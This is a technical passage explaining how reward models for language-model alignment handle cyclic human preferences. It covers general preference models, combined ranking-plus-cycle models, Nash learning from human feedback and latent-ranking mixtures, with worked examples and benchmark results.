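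The logistic function then turns this score into a choice probability, $\sigma(s)$. The score is called *skew-symmetric* because swapping the two responses changes its sign. The two probabilities for a pair therefore add up to 1.

Take the vectors

$$A = (1,\ 0), \qquad B = (-0.5,\ 0.69), \qquad C = (-0.5,\ -0.69).$$

The score for A over B is $1 \times 0.69 - 0 \times (-0.5) = 0.69$. For B over C it is $(-0.5)(-0.69) - (0.69)(-0.5) = 0.69$, and for C over A it is $(-0.5)(0) - (-0.69)(1) = 0.69$. Since $\sigma(0.69)$ is about two thirds, the model reproduces the votes of Dana, Eli and Fay. Longer vectors would give a stronger cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, where each option always beats one of the others.

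The model reduces to Bradley-Terry when every response has the same second number, say 1, because the score is then $a_i - a_j$, an ordinary reward gap. For more complicated patterns, the model uses several pairs of numbers per response and adds up their scores, with weights that depend on the prompt. With enough pairs, it can represent any set of choice probabilities between 0 and 1.

An alternative is a network that takes both responses as input together and predicts the winner. It can also represent cycles, but its prediction may change with the order of the responses. Comparing every pair among 64 responses also takes 2,016 passes through the network, even if each pair is processed in only one order. The general preference model processes each response once and computes all the comparisons from the resulting 64 vectors.

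### Cycles that researchers built

To test the general preference model, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues constructed cycles from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which an AI model had rated responses on qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. The general preference model correctly predicted 100% of the comparisons in all four sets of cycles, against 50.0 to 62.9% for Bradley-Terry. The test used the training data with different comparison pairs, so it shows that the model can represent a cycle but is much weaker evidence that it can find one among unfamiliar responses.

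A scalar reward produces a ranking, and any ranking gets at most two of the three choices in a cycle right, so its accuracy can't exceed 67%. Bradley-Terry's 62% is close to that limit, although the paper compares it to random guessing.

On RewardBench, which contains pairs with a known better response, the best version of the general preference model raised accuracy from 74.9% to 82.3% for a 2-billion-parameter model and from 90.6% to 91.9% for one with 8 billion. The gain may not come from representing cycles, since separate pairs cannot contain a cycle. It also shrank in later tests on RewardBench 2, where *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* found that the general preference model beat Bradley-Terry by at most half a point with the smaller model and did no better with the larger one.

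The researchers then trained a language model with each kind of preference model and had GPT-4-turbo judge the resulting answers against its own. Models trained with the general preference model won more comparisons than those trained with Bradley-Terry in all 12 settings. Their answers were also longer, and once the evaluation corrected for length, they did worse in 10 of the 12. The extra wins may therefore come more from the judge favoring longer answers than from the general preference model capturing human preferences better.

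### Splitting a ranking from a cycle

Suppose a fourth recipe, D, is better than A, B and C, which still form a cycle. With only two numbers per response, the general preference model cannot represent this. The vectors for A, B and C in the example add up to $(0, 0)$, so

$$s(D, A) + s(D, B) + s(D, C) = 0$$

whatever vector D has. If D beats one of the three, it must lose to another. More numbers per response can solve this case, but *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* proves that for any fixed length of vector, some cycle leaves no room for a response that beats all its members.

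The paper's solution is to give each response both a scalar reward and a vector:

$$s(i, j) = \underbrace{r_i - r_j}_{\text{ranking}} + \underbrace{v_i^{\top} W v_j}_{\text{cycle}}.$$

Here $W$ is a fixed matrix that makes the second part skew-symmetric. If D has a reward of 3 and A, B and C have 0, D beats all three as long as the cyclic part stays below 3. Among A, B and C, the rewards cancel, so the cyclic part determines which one is preferred in each pair.

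The researchers again built their test from UltraFeedback, adding a dominant response to each cycle. Accuracy rose first to about 75% and then towards 100%. A model scores 75% if it recognises the dominant response but guesses within the cycle. The combined model learned to recognise the dominant response faster than the general preference model did, and ended with higher accuracy. On the ordinary comparisons in RewardBench 2, it beat the best alternative by 1.2 points on the smaller model and by 0.9 on the larger one.

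A large cyclic part does not prove that people's preferences contain cycles, so its size is not a reliable measure of intransitivity. The cyclic part is cleanly separated from the ranking only if the vectors average zero. In one trained model, whose vectors all had length 1, the average was about $(0.13, -0.51)$. Comparing a response with that average produces something like a second reward, so the model's cyclic part also carried information about the ranking.

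The researchers also changed the weights of the two parts while training a language model. In the first round, the ranking counted double and the cyclic part did not count at all. Later rounds moved towards equal weights. With the smaller preference model, this raised the length-corrected win rate on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark from 43.0% to 44.8%. These results also came from AI judges.

### Nash learning

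A preference model that can represent cycles leaves developers without a score to maximise. *Nash learning from human feedback*, which Google DeepMind introduced, handles this in two stages. As *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) explains, developers first train a model of the choice probabilities and then look for a Nash equilibrium, a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Let $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ be the probability that a response from language model $\pi$ beats one from language model $\pi'$. The goal is

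$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

The solution wins at least half the time on average against any opponent. In practice, developers add penalties that keep both models close to the reference model.

One family of methods uses self-play to approach the equilibrium. The current model writes several responses to a prompt, the preference model estimates how often each beats the others, and training makes those that win more often more likely. When preferences form a cycle, the response that training favours can keep changing from round to round, so the theory guarantees only that the average of the successive models approaches the equilibrium.

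If the cycle is perfectly balanced, the equilibrium uses A, B and C a third of the time each. The result is less obvious when the cycle is uneven, as when 40% of people rank the recipes A, B, C, another 40% rank them C, A, B, and the remaining 20% rank them B, C, A.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people who rank it first | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Ordinary RLHF, no penalty | 100% | 0% | 0% |
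| Nash learning, no penalties | 20% | 20% | 60% |

People prefer recipe A to B 80% of the time, B to C 60% and C to A 60%. A wins the most comparisons overall, so ordinary RLHF would always produce it, although 60% of people prefer C to A. The Nash mixture wins half the time against each recipe. C has the largest share of the mixture because only C beats A.

Liu, Long and colleagues show that, without ties or penalties, Nash learning settles on a single response if and only if a Condorcet winner exists. They present the mixtures that arise otherwise as a way to preserve minority preferences. But in the mixture above, A's share is only half the share of people who support it, and a minority isn't guaranteed any share. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that if 51% of people prefer one of two responses, both RLHF and Nash learning without penalties choose it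 every time. If that support fell to 49%, both would always choose the other response.

Even choosing the majority's favourite is open to dispute. In an example from Liu, Long and colleagues, two of five annotators rank three responses in the order 1, 2, 3, and the other three rank them in the order 3, 1, 2. Nash learning picks response 3, which a majority prefers to each alternative. RLHF picks response 1, which has the best average rank and is nobody's last choice. A developer who wants to avoid answers that some users strongly dislike might prefer response 1.

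A mixture can also be unwelcome in itself. Variety may be welcome in recipes, but someone who asks twice whether to report a colleague should not get opposite advice because of a random draw. If the cycle arose by chance in a small panel's votes, the variety doesn't reflect anyone's preferences.

Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, object that planning for the worst opponent is too pessimistic. They propose starting from a response and repeatedly replacing it, favouring replacements that people prefer to the current one. They prove that when the part of the preferences that no scalar reward can represent is small, their method and Nash learning both stay close to an ordinary RLHF solution. Most of the remaining correction happens by the second step. The choice between methods therefore matters little unless human preferences contain substantial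 cycles.

### When extra flexibility fits noise

A model that can represent any cycle can also memorise accidental ones, such as those that come from guessing. If each response has a scalar score, two of the gaps among three responses determine the third. A fully flexible model can fit all three gaps independently, so it can reproduce any three labels.

Restricting the model reduces the risk of overfitting. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (2025) assumes that a few hidden factors explain most of the choice probabilities. On results from professional tennis and the computer game StarCraft II, its method did better than the alternatives where outcomes were intransitive and remained competitive where they mostly fitted a ranking. The evidence that the method avoids overfitting may not carry over to preference datasets, because a response may appear in only one comparison,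 while a player can meet many opponents.

Developers can test for overfitting by hiding some pairs during training and checking whether the flexible model predicts people's choices on them better than Bradley-Terry does. The hidden pairs should include all three pairs from some triples, because testing on single pairs measures general accuracy and provides little evidence about cycles.

### Several rankings instead of a cycle

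The cycle among the recipes disappears once each judgment is labelled with the person who made it. Separate scores for Dana, Eli and Fay fit every choice, without vectors or equilibria. These scores are also more useful to the developer, because a model can offer B to a user known to resemble Eli, whereas an even mixture of the three recipes would give that user his favourite only a third of the time.

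When the record does not identify the judges, developers can try to infer the groups. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, did this for the choices of seven AI models. Their formula assumes that each answer comes from one of several hidden rankings:

$$P(i \succ j) = \sum_k \pi_k \left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + (1 - \alpha_k)\,\sigma(\theta_{ik} - \theta_{jk})\right].$$

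Here $\pi_k$ is the probability of using ranking $k$, $\theta_{ik}$ is the score of item $i$ in that ranking, and $\alpha_k$ is the chance of a pure guess.

The models compared jokes, people in moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes, with 50 items in each set. In nearly every case, their choices violated strong stochastic transitivity by more than a single ranking with independent noise would allow. This remained true when the researchers analysed each wording and presentation order separately. To check for overfitting, they hid a fifth of the pairs at a time. The mixture predicted the hidden pairs at least as well as Bradley-Terry in most cases, with the largest gains on half-lives and moral dilemmas.

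These results concern AI models, and the hidden rankings do not necessarily reflect different values. For city populations, two of the rankings inferred from DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third, while the main one placed it 41st, which looks like confusion about a fact. Near-duplicate options can also cause violations of the strong condition, so such violations do not prove that there are several rankings. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot separate correlated noise from a mixture of rankings.

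They also fitted the mixture to human answers from the Moral Machine experiment, in which people decide whom a runaway car should hit. The fit divided the judgments into three groups of 59%, 26% and 15%. The largest group tended to spare children and pregnant women, and the second spared law-abiding people of high status. Pooling answers from people with such different priorities could produce cycles, but the analysis does not report how many cycles there were.

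Pairwise choices do not determine the number or size of such groups, so both depend on the assumptions of the mixture model. Suppose half of a population ranks the recipes A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly. Every pair also splits evenly if half rank them B, A, C and half rank them C, A, B, but the favourites are then B and C instead of A and C. Kim and colleagues therefore work out the range of group sizes that the comparisons allow, and choose a language model that gives each group's favourite at least some share.

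Asking each annotator to rank three responses would distinguish the two populations. It would also show whether a majority cycle exists and whose rankings produce it, but not whether any annotator's own choices are cyclic.
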